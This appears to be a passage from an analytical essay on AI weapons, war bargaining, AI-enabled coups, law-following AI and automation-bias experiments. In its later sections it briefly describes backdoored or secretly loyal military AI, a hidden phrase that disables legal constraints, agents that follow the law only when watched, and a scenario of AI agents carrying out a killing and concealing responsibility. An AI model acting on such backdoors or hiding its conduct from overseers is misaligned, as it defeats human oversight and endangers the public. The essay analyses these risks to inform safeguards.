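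Between equal rivals, the worry is small clashes. A government might send uncrewed aircraft into a place where it would not risk a pilot, and its rival might shoot them down more readily than crewed ones. Each incident would be minor, but there would be more of them, and any could escalate. This is the case in the third row of the table, where both sides lose less by fighting than before and even a disagreement of 0.15 rules out a deal.

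On this argument, better weapons make the problem worse because they save more of the attacker's soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield and not to field all-machine formations. This follows from their reasoning, but it asks governments to keep their own soldiers in danger so that the risk of casualties deters war, which would probably be hard to justify to the soldiers' families. Their other main proposal, more openness about what the weapons can do and how autonomous they are, seems easier to accept and should also reduce disagreements about who would win.

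The paper argues from earlier scholarship and doesn't test its claims, though experiments on public support for such wars, covered later, come closer to doing so. Kyle Bogosian, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument applies equally well to remote-controlled vehicles, which also keep soldiers out of danger. He has a point, but Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that remote control can't replace a whole army because it needs operators and radio links. On this view, remote-controlled drones already make small wars more tempting, and autonomy would do the same for large ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that public support for a war tends to fade as it drags on and casualties rise. A war with few casualties on one side might therefore last longer, so autonomous weapons could lead to larger wars as well as more of them.

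### Lives saved against the risk of nuclear war

Even if AI weapons started more wars, they might save lives overall by keeping soldiers out of them. Aguirre, the physicist behind the $40 million estimate, argued in 2020 that they almost certainly would not. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, he compares the soldiers whom machines would spare with the people who would die in a nuclear war. Replacing the soldiers costs lives on balance if

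increase in the chance of nuclear war × deaths in a nuclear war > soldiers spared

If machines spare 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people, raising the probability of nuclear war by 1 in 80,000 would cancel the benefit. Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of such a war over the next few decades, and puts the deaths in its first year at 1 billion to 7 billion. If AI weapons raised that chance by a tenth (from 10% to 11%, for example), the expected additional deaths would range from roughly 500,000 to 150 million.

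A sceptic replying to the post estimated that automation would save some 650,000 lives over thirty years if it cut deaths in wars involving states, then about 87,000 a year, by a quarter. With middling values of a 10% chance and 4 billion deaths, Aguirre's increase of a tenth would raise the chance to 11% and add 40 million expected deaths, about sixty times the number of lives saved. The sceptic accepted that this would outweigh the benefit but thought an increase of a tenth too pessimistic. On the same values, however, a rise from 10% to 10.016% would be enough to cancel the benefit. The benefit is larger than the expected loss only near the bottom of Aguirre's ranges, where the loss is 500,000 lives.

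But by the same arithmetic, if AI weapons made nuclear war very slightly less likely, that benefit would outweigh the harm of a great many extra small wars. Aguirre's comparison convincingly shows that the effect on nuclear war matters most, but it can't show whether that effect is good or bad. The increase of a tenth is an illustration and isn't based on any measurement.

### Arms races

Governments could accept all of this and still build the weapons, because each would be worse off if only its rivals had them. For example, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites one account of the war in Ukraine in which about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range. Each army therefore gains by letting the drone guide itself when the signal drops. The paper also conjectures that heavy casualties and trouble recruiting push armies toward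 such drones. Governance talks held before the war had little effect once this competition began, even though drones with human pilots are fairly easy to observe. An agreement not to change a drone's software would be much harder to check.

Aguirre describes a second pressure. An army wants its weapons to be predictable, but if they are fighting other machines, an enemy can exploit whatever it can predict. Competition would therefore favour weapons that react faster and that their users understand less well.

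Arms races are expensive, but many have ended without war. Sudden shifts in the balance of power are more dangerous. Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a deal, because the state gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Its rival may therefore decide to fight while it still can. Aguirre notes that software-based weapons can improve much faster than ships or aircraft, which would make such shifts more common.

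*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) says that smaller wars are likely to speed up the race by giving armies somewhere to test AI weapons and learn from one another. This could make war between great powers more likely, it says, depending partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

### From a conventional war to a nuclear one

Kempkey and colleagues come closest in recent work to testing how small wars could turn into large ones. They break the process into steps and multiply them:

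risk = number of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those with pressure to escalate × share in which attempts to calm things down fail

They don't put numbers on the steps, so the ones here are invented for illustration. With 50 smaller wars, shares of 20% and 20%, and a failure rate of 2%, the chance of at least one great-power war is about 4%. If cheaper force leads to 75 smaller wars, the chance rises to about 6%. If the number of smaller wars stays at 50 but the failure rate rises to 6%, the chance is about 12%. So AI weapons may add more risk by making crises harder to stop than by starting more wars.

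The paper judges it "somewhat likely" that AI will raise the risk through proxy wars, in which great powers back opposing sides, though it says the increase may be small. The main difficulty for this view is that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars, and none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Chinese soldiers did fight each other in Korea, which is an exception if China counts as a great power. The paper argues that the risk was high throughout and that people managed it, citing 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984. One could also conclude that leaders with nuclear weapons are extremely reluctant to fight each other. Either way, crisis managers had hours to decide and ways to talk to the other side, and AI could leave them less time.

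Suppose a nuclear power uses uncrewed boats and aircraft to seize an island from an ally of another nuclear power. The second power sends its own machines, and the two forces start destroying each other within minutes. The first power started a war of aggression, so this counts as misuse even if a mistake later turns the war nuclear.

Speed is the first problem. Garcia warns that leaders in such a crisis may feel compelled to approve responses in advance, before they understand what is happening. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which both sides have programmed their "red lines" into vast drone forces, and one automated response triggers the next until nearly everyone is dead. The scenario is hypothetical, and it requires governments to give up almost every chance to stop the fighting.

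Then some of the machines come near nuclear forces. Maas and colleagues give the example of naval drones that can track submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A country that expects to lose those submarines might fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate, even if the drones are only watching. Fearon's model helps to explain why this is so dangerous. Peace breaks down if

A's chance of winning if A attacks first − A's chance of winning if B does > cA + cB

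The left side can never exceed 1. As long as both governments expect nuclear retaliation to do them more harm than everything they are quarrelling over is worth, the right side is larger than 1, so no advantage from striking first is big enough to exceed it. If one government comes to believe, even wrongly, that it could destroy the other's missiles first, it will expect both to lose less in a war and to gain more by striking first.

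Finally, an early-warning radar could stop working without anyone knowing whether the cause was a fault, a cyberattack or a drone, or whose drone it was. Maas and colleagues call it "catalytic escalation" when a third party sets off a nuclear war between two countries by interfering with their command systems. Even when the defenders know which enemy attacked, they may take the attack for the start of a nuclear strike if the radar serves both conventional and nuclear forces.

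Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely, from automated launch decisions to disinformation in a crisis, and they see much more potential for catastrophe in these than in autonomous weapons alone. They cite one estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people, and another that smoke from 100 bombs on cities could put as many as two billion at risk of starvation, though scientists still dispute the climate models. The likelihood that AI would lead to such a war is much less certain than the scale of the harm. The six pathways are hypothetical, Maas and colleagues attach no probabilities to them, and they report that few governments seem interested in automating the decision to launch.

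### The case that AI weapons would make war rarer or less deadly

Critics of these arguments reply that machines would save lives. If two armies of machines fight, they may destroy a lot of equipment but kill few people. The sceptic who answered Aguirre adds that an incident with few human deaths is less likely to escalate, because governments have less to avenge. So even if states start conflicts more readily, fewer people could die in conflict overall. The claim about escalation challenges Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who assume that small clashes between machines will tend to grow. Both positions are reasonable guesses about how leaders react, and neither follows from the bargaining model.

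Bogosian thinks robots could do good or harm, with more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions. That fits the point about stakes. A country fighting for its survival will fight with or without machines, so using them mostly saves its soldiers. But a country deciding whether to intervene abroad might stay out if it had to send soldiers.

Machines could also spare civilians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the argument that they would choose targets without the fear, anger and stress that lead soldiers to commit war crimes. A contributor to the forum discussion *On AI Weapons* hopes that they would free professional soldiers to concentrate on resolving conflicts. If precise weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war, the number of similar wars would have to more than double for total civilian deaths to rise. But, as with the massacre in the market,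 precise weapons spare civilians only if the user wants to spare them.

Weaker states may gain too. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI is helping fairly cheap systems to find and destroy far more expensive ones, and that a small specialised model in a cheap drone can matter more in war than a much more powerful general model. A country that could never afford a large air force might afford these drones. In the bargaining model, if both sides recognise that the weaker side has grown stronger, it gets a better deal without a war. But a stronger neighbour may prefer to attack before the new weapons arrive, as in Powell's account.

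Cheap defence is probably the strongest reason for optimism. If drones can stop tanks and ships at a small fraction of their price, invading becomes more expensive even for a country that has its own drones. In the last row of the table, which shows this case, the defender's costs fall, making it less willing to give way, but the invader's costs rise by more, so the two sides can disagree by 0.5 and still find a deal. Kempkey and colleagues say the war in Ukraine arguably shows technology favouring the defender, but they warn that future AI weapons could reverse this.

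But a defence deters only if the attacker knows about it. Much of a drone force's value lies in its software and tactics, which the defender has good reason to hide, whereas warships and fortresses are visible. Japan had the same problem in 1904, when it was stronger than the Russians believed and had no safe way to convince them of it.

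## Whether armed machines would free rulers from depending on soldiers

A ruler who orders a war or a massacre needs other people to carry it out, which the bargaining model leaves out by treating a state as one person. Those people can refuse, desert, warn the victims or turn their weapons on the ruler. In the third route to catastrophe, rule by force, machines take over enough of this work that refusal no longer matters. How much difference this would make depends partly on how often refusal has prevented killing.

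### From many accomplices to a few

The fullest statement of the argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson also discussed it in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, from soldiers to civil servants, each with some chance to obstruct it. If AI can do their jobs, whoever controls the AI needs far fewer of them.

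The paper describes three ways this could go wrong. A head of state could openly make military AI loyal to one person instead of to the law. An insider could give the AI a secret loyalty before the army adopts it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

A plot is more likely to stay secret when fewer people are involved. As a rough illustration, suppose each plotter has a 3% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is about 5% with 100 plotters (0.97^100) and about 86% with five.

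*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) draws the same contrast, using the example of an AI company executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's next system with a few trusted researchers. An executive has no army, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways to take over someone else's automated one, including backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders and cyberattacks. It adds that a group outside government could build its own from scratch. Building one seems much the hardest option, because an arms factory is difficult to hide.

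The same work describes a shorter path for a dictator already in power, who builds a military and police force of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and put down any uprising. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government currently cannot treat its security forces too badly, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The population can also threaten to revolt. Automation would weaken both checks, since machines have no relatives among the protesters and better surveillance could stop a protest before it grows.

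Some later work focuses less on sudden coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research finding that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders extend their own powers. It analyses a form of this decline in which officials still sign the orders, but machines determine which orders are feasible. This could happen without anyone being killed, but a ruler who later decided to use force might find few people left in a position to object.

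One reply is that human soldiers are a poor safeguard, since fear and anger lead some of them to commit war crimes. Heller (2023) expects machines to eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers ever have. That reply is weaker when the order itself is criminal, because a soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd out of disgust or fear, which a machine without anger would also lack.

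### What researchers know about defection

Most of the statistical evidence comes from research on mass uprisings. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. They argue that this is partly because soldiers are more reluctant to attack peaceful crowds, and more willing to change sides when they don't fear for their own lives.

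These figures may overstate the gap. A peaceful movement that fails early is easier to overlook than a failed rebellion, which leaves bodies and news reports. One newer dataset contains nearly three times as many nonviolent episodes as an earlier one that Chenoweth helped compile, and many of the additions failed.

Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) report in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that a nonviolent campaign is substantially more likely to succeed if the security forces defect. They count shirking as defection, so the term covers a soldier who ignores an order to shoot as well as one who joins the protesters. But they also find that brutal repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly, which suggests that rulers can often find enough people who will obey.

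Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026) described the evidence that nonviolence increases defection as "limited and mixed" in *Disaggregating Defection*. They blame this partly on measures that lump different kinds of disloyalty together. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because soldiers may abandon a ruler who is already losing. In that case, replacing soldiers with machines would prevent defections but do less about the weakness that led to them.

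Research on who serves in the army is more directly relevant to armed machines. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* finds that conscription roughly doubles the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign begins in a given country and year. Conscription is also associated with larger protests and more defections. A survey experiment in the same work suggests this is partly because people expect less repression from an army of conscripts. By contrast, a study summarised by Peace Science Digest found fewer defections in countries whose security forces were more specialised, with separate units for separate tasks.

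An automated army would have no conscripts and a small staff of specialists, so both findings suggest there would be fewer defections. It would also discourage people from protesting. That could make a dictatorship more secure while leading it to kill fewer people, because rulers seldom have to carry out threats that everyone believes. Rule by machine could therefore be a political disaster while causing far fewer than 10 million deaths.

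### Moscow in 1991 and Rwanda in 1994

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms announced that they had taken power, and sent tanks into Moscow. They were holding Gorbachev at his holiday home. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd of tens of thousands around it. Some tank crews switched to Yeltsin's side. The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles, and the army withdrew on 21 August. Human Rights Watch (2012) counts the plotters among the leaders who failed because their troops would not fire on the people.

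An assault through that crowd could have killed hundreds. The plotters had plenty of troops in the city but not one dependable unit willing to attack. A fairly small force of obedient machines might have carried out the assault instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out of it. In South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, several commanders also refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

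But a ruler can often replace people who refuse. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army found another commander, and its troops killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

Refusal was much less common in Rwanda. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi. Many of the killers used machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part, an average of two or three killings each. The genocide needed many participants, and its organisers found them, sometimes by threatening those who held back. Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare, kept most of the killing out of his province for about two weeks. Then the government dismissed him, the massacres began there too, and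 he did not survive the genocide.

At the earlier worked example's $20,000 per death, killing 500,000 people with machines would have cost $10 billion, several times what Rwanda's economy produced in a year. Using people is still much cheaper for a poor government that can mobilise part of the population against the rest.

Nobody can count the massacres that refusal prevented, but the two cases suggest that the number of people who refuse is a bad guide to whether refusal will prevent one. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and needs 5,000 of them for a massacre. If 90% refuse, 10,000 are still willing, twice as many as the ruler needs. The other 90,000 save lives only if enough of them obstruct the killers, or if the ruler stops for fear that they will. Replacing the 5,000 with machines would then make little difference. The ruler would need a machine force strong enough to hold off the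 90,000, which would have to be closer to an army than a death squad.

Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has sometimes decided who rules a country, as in Moscow, but it has failed to stop some of the worst massacres. If armed machines made refusal impossible, the larger effect might come later, because cruel governments that would otherwise have fallen would stay in power. Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths that would add.

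### What rulers would still need people for

The Rwandan case supports the general objection that rulers who want willing killers have usually found them. Better AI doesn't weaken this objection, because it is about people. But willing killers tend to come from a party, an ethnic group or a well-paid guard, and they expect something in return. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research on why rulers both need and fear their armed forces. Machines would be most useful to a ruler with money and hardly any followers.

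A ruler who replaced soldiers with armed machines would still depend on technicians, fuel and spare parts. The American Predator drone had no pilot on board, yet it needed more people to run it than a fighter aircraft did. The ruler could use the machines to threaten the mechanics, but the threat would be weak if the same mechanics kept those machines working. It would have to come from machines at another base, and the ruler would then depend on the mechanics there.

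This dependence restrains a long campaign more than a quick one. The Moscow coup lasted three days, and a force with enough fuel and spare parts could run for that long without anyone's help. Mechanics are also further from the killing than soldiers, and may not know what the next flight is for. Robots that do repairs would weaken this restraint further. Advanced chips are harder to replace, so a foreign supplier might keep some influence, much as the fear of losing American aid may have restrained Egypt's army in 2011.

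Sabotage is different because better AI could help either the attacker or the defender. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack may give the attacker control of an automated army, not just disable it. A stolen password could not make an army of human soldiers change sides. A ruler worried about this might split the machines into several forces that run on separate systems, but each force would need its own trusted staff, so the ruler would still depend on some of the people they hoped to do without.

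Rulers also depend on people to collect taxes, search houses, question suspects and keep the electricity on. AI could take over much of the office work and surveillance fairly soon, but work inside people's homes will probably need people for longer. A ruler who only wants to destroy a population can skip most of this work, so dependence on these workers is a weaker safeguard against genocide than against lasting tyranny.

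### Weapons that refuse illegal orders

Armies expect subordinates to refuse some orders, such as a command to harm innocent civilians. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that designers can make AI refuse certain commands too, as chatbots do, even though most people agree that AI is not a moral agent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave any room for the kind of disobedience people are capable of.

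The most developed proposal is *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. It contrasts two kinds of loyal AI agent. A law-following agent serves its user but refuses to break important laws, such as core parts of criminal and constitutional law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that benefits its user and the risk seems worth taking. In one of the paper's scenarios, a president who is losing an election orders a military team of AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents carry out the killing and hide who was responsible.

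The threat of punishment restrains human officials but not AI agents, so the agents have to be designed to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that the US Congress fund government AI agents only after the government proves, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. They focus on domestic powers such as policing and surveillance, where a ruler would need help against opponents at home.

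The law is harder for software to apply in war. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that the rule against excessive civilian harm depends on judging military advantage, which may be impossible to calculate in the abstract. An overly cautious weapon might refuse to attack a lawful target and leave soldiers on its own side exposed. These are good reasons not to let software settle every close case, but they matter less for an order to fire on an unarmed crowd, where the law is clear. A weapon that refused only flagrantly unlawful orders would do some of what the Alpha officers did.

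### Shared authorisation

Another approach leaves the decision to people but requires more of them to take part. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, requiring several parties to authorise its use, and restricting where the weapons work. If an army has 10,000 armed drones and no commander may control more than 200, using all of them takes 50 commanders. If each commander has a 3% chance of leaking, as assumed earlier, the chance that all 50 keep quiet is about 22%, compared with 97% for a single commander.

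The next table shows the effect of requiring several approvals. It assumes that each official, deciding independently, would approve 30% of unlawful orders and 95% of lawful ones.

| Approvals required | Unlawful order passes | Lawful order passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 2 of 2 | 9% | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 86% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 98% |

Requiring four approvals out of five blocks as many unlawful orders as requiring three out of three, and it holds up fewer lawful ones. But most of this protection comes from the officials deciding independently. If the president appoints all five and can dismiss them immediately, the share of unlawful orders that are approved could be close to 100%.

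ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, mainly to preserve military effectiveness. This minimum would also limit a ruler somewhat, because thousands of attacks would need many people to approve them. One loyal officer approving attacks in batches would remove that limit, so the law would have to restrict how many attacks one person can approve.

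### What would defeat these limits

The government that these limits are meant to restrain usually owns the machines, which weakens all of the limits. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that an unscrupulous government could turn off the "ethical switch". In the United States, the main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, and Forethought points out that the department could rescind it at any time. A statute would be harder to remove. A government can also change suppliers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Pentagon did this when it ordered Anthropic's AI out of its systems over the company's limits.

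Someone could also get around a limit without removing it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention a secret phrase that switches off the legal constraints, and an agent that obeys the law only while people are watching it. A ruler could also give a law-abiding weapon false information that makes an unarmed crowd look like an armed column. Human soldiers can be deceived too, but they may notice children in the crowd and doubt what they were told.

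*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing power among several forces or systems works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Giving five officials separate keys, for instance, provides little protection if one administrator can install new software on every drone.

The law itself may be the hardest problem. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that a legal requirement of this kind would not intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. But if a ruler's lawyers can decide what the law means, or a parliament the ruler controls can rewrite it, a law-following weapon will follow the new version. The safeguard therefore works best in countries whose courts still work, and it offers the least protection against the rulers most likely to order a massacre.

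## Experiments on voters, commanders and operators

A democracy whose courts still work could misuse AI weapons too, but its leaders would need the cooperation, or at least the indifference, of many people. Voters have to tolerate the war, commanders have to choose force when they have other options, and operators have to approve the targets. Researchers can't ask participants to carry out a massacre, so their experiments on these three groups test more ordinary decisions that could make one easier: whether to support an attack, retaliate or accept a machine's advice. Most of the experiments on voters and commanders involve drones with human pilots rather than AI weapons, but both keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger.

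### Public support for wars without casualties

In the bargaining model, soldiers' deaths discourage leaders from going to war, and for an elected leader much of that pressure comes from voters. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, showed Americans mock news stories about a planned US attack. Each reader saw one randomly assigned version, and the versions differed only in whether the attack would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Drones raised support only moderately, with an effect about as large as that of the reader's gender or the attack's chance of success.

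Two polls cited by Walsh and Schulzke give a rough idea of the scale. In June 2014, 56% of Americans favoured drone strikes against the Islamic State and 43% favoured strikes by manned aircraft. That September, 71% favoured air strikes in Iraq, but only 39% favoured sending ground troops. The polls asked different questions at different times, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the political advantage seems to come from keeping troops off the ground, which manned aircraft already do.

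Two years later, Walsh helped cast doubt on the book's main result. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, pointed out that leaders may choose drones for the conflicts that would be most dangerous for ground troops, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from those who read about a ground attack. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led readers to believe that the weather had decided between drones and troops, and support for using drones was then no higher than for using troops.

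FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, lists this as a failed replication. That seems a little harsh, because the researchers changed the stories on purpose. The original readers may have preferred the drone attack, though not because it spared soldiers. Presidents don't usually choose weapons because of the weather, so real voters can draw the same conclusions about a conflict as the original readers did, and a president who announces a drone campaign may get the extra support anyway. A dissertation, *Prone to Drone*, supports the older view. In its experiments, people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and were more willing to support force as a result. The effect on voters is probably real in some settings, but it looks too small to make a reluctant public eager to use force.

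Critics of drones worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when mistakes have milder consequences. Walsh and Schulzke tested for it by giving readers a story about a risky operation with nonviolent alternatives. Readers wanted to try the alternatives first, whichever weapon the story mentioned. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding may not apply when a government says it has run out of alternatives, as governments that want a war usually do.

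Readers also seemed to care more about the likelihood of harming foreign civilians when no American soldier was at risk. In another experiment, some readers were told to expect few civilian deaths and others to expect many, and then both groups read the same account of what happened. Those who had expected few deaths reacted more negatively. A government that promised to spare civilians but killed them anyway could therefore lose public support, provided that voters found out.

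Experiments on autonomous weapons are scarcer. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) found that Americans' attitudes to such weapons depended heavily on whether they believed the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (Walsh, 2015) found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, though they also blamed its designers and programmers. So a leader probably can't shift all the blame for civilian deaths onto a machine, but may be able to share it with the company that built the weapon.

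Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans answering questions online, often on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose workers are younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. It provides little information about how people would feel after a year of war.

### Commanders who lose a drone

Simmons-Edler and colleagues worried that small clashes between machines would grow into wars, while the sceptic who answered Aguirre thought that incidents with few deaths would be easier to contain. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested a similar question with 28 players who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team played an American planning staff helping an invented ally, Dakastan, in a dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. The scenario differed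 between teams only in what was shot down. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that lost a crew. The drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one officer concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These teams settled on diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force.

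Seven teams is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment with 158 US officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They too responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so revenge for deaths can't fully explain the difference.

This is fairly good evidence that losing one drone provokes less retaliation than losing one crew. But drones could still make war more likely if they lead to enough extra shootdowns. For example, if shooting down a crewed aircraft had a 5% chance of starting a war and shooting down a drone had a 1% chance, five times as many shootdowns would cancel the benefit. Such an increase is plausible, because governments send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot, and another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames showed that players could be more willing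 to shoot at a drone. Twice as many flights, each two and a half times as likely to end in a shootdown, would produce five times as many shootdowns.

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) accepts both parts of this argument, that drones encourage leaders to use force and that the operations that follow are less likely to grow into wider conflicts. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated drone losses to bring stronger responses, sooner in countries with few drones to spare. One of the drone teams threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. An aggressor might still learn from the first few incidents that it can probe a neighbour's defences at little risk.

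Autonomous forces may behave differently, because they can react before anyone has discussed what to do. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, a research organisation, describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems in which the speed of the machines led to inadvertent escalation. This is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's result, because Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to talk about one clear event, while RAND's players had handed some of their reactions to machines. RAND's players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. That seems dangerous, because what may impress an enemy is that people are less able to stop the fighting.

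RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals in a crisis, especially attempts to calm it. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, which fits the proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues to keep soldiers on the battlefield. But RAND ran only one exploratory game, which can show that machine speed might cause escalation, but not how often, or whether slower forces would have avoided it.

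Breaking Defense describes a more recent game for experts, in which China and the United States both send large uncrewed forces into a crisis in the South China Sea. AI runs some of the machines, and people steer others remotely, which sharply limits what the operators can perceive even when the link works. Commanders in such a crisis might not know what had happened or who had started it. Lin-Greenberg's players, by contrast, knew which aircraft they had lost and who had shot it down, which probably made restraint easier.

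### Operators who accept bad advice

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's advice too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as attacking a family's car because the software misidentifies it as a military vehicle. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting reliable advice from a machine.

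*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the person answered, and the person could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right.

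People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for people with a middling background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is correct.

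Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring mistakes. They repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice by looking carefully at the aircraft.

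| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% look low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those where the AI was right. The last row is more useful for thinking about a targeting support system. If the software proposed 1,000 targets and 100 were wrong, reviewers who performed like the public would approve about 18 of the wrong ones, and reviewers who performed like the cadets would approve about 8.

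Real reviewers could easily do worse than the participants, who had to give their own answer before they heard the AI's. Someone working through a target list sees the AI's answer first. The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are right, a reviewer sees nine correct targets, on average, for every wrong one, and is probably tempted to stop checking.

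Both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, though this may reflect confidence in their first answer more than distrust of AI. This tendency would sometimes save civilians, but not when the system's advice is not to fire. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

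### Training, time limits and explanations

The cadets' better results may come from their training, but the comparison can't establish this because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were already better at the task, they took the test three years after the public did, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The difference in results remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, and knowledge of and trust in AI. None of these factors predicted who would follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that knowing about AI protects people from automation bias, although the analysis covered only 870 trials and could have missed a modest effect.

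The effect of time pressure is hard to isolate in these experiments because the harder rounds gave people less time, hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Together, these changes made people in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Seven seconds may be enough to recognise the shape of a wing, but even the 20 seconds that reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent on a target would be very little time to decide whether someone is a fighter.

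Requiring software to explain its recommendations doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues report that explanations can increase it if they are simplistic or take too much effort to follow. The most effective designs make people check the answer for themselves, but a commander in a hurry may not allow time for that.

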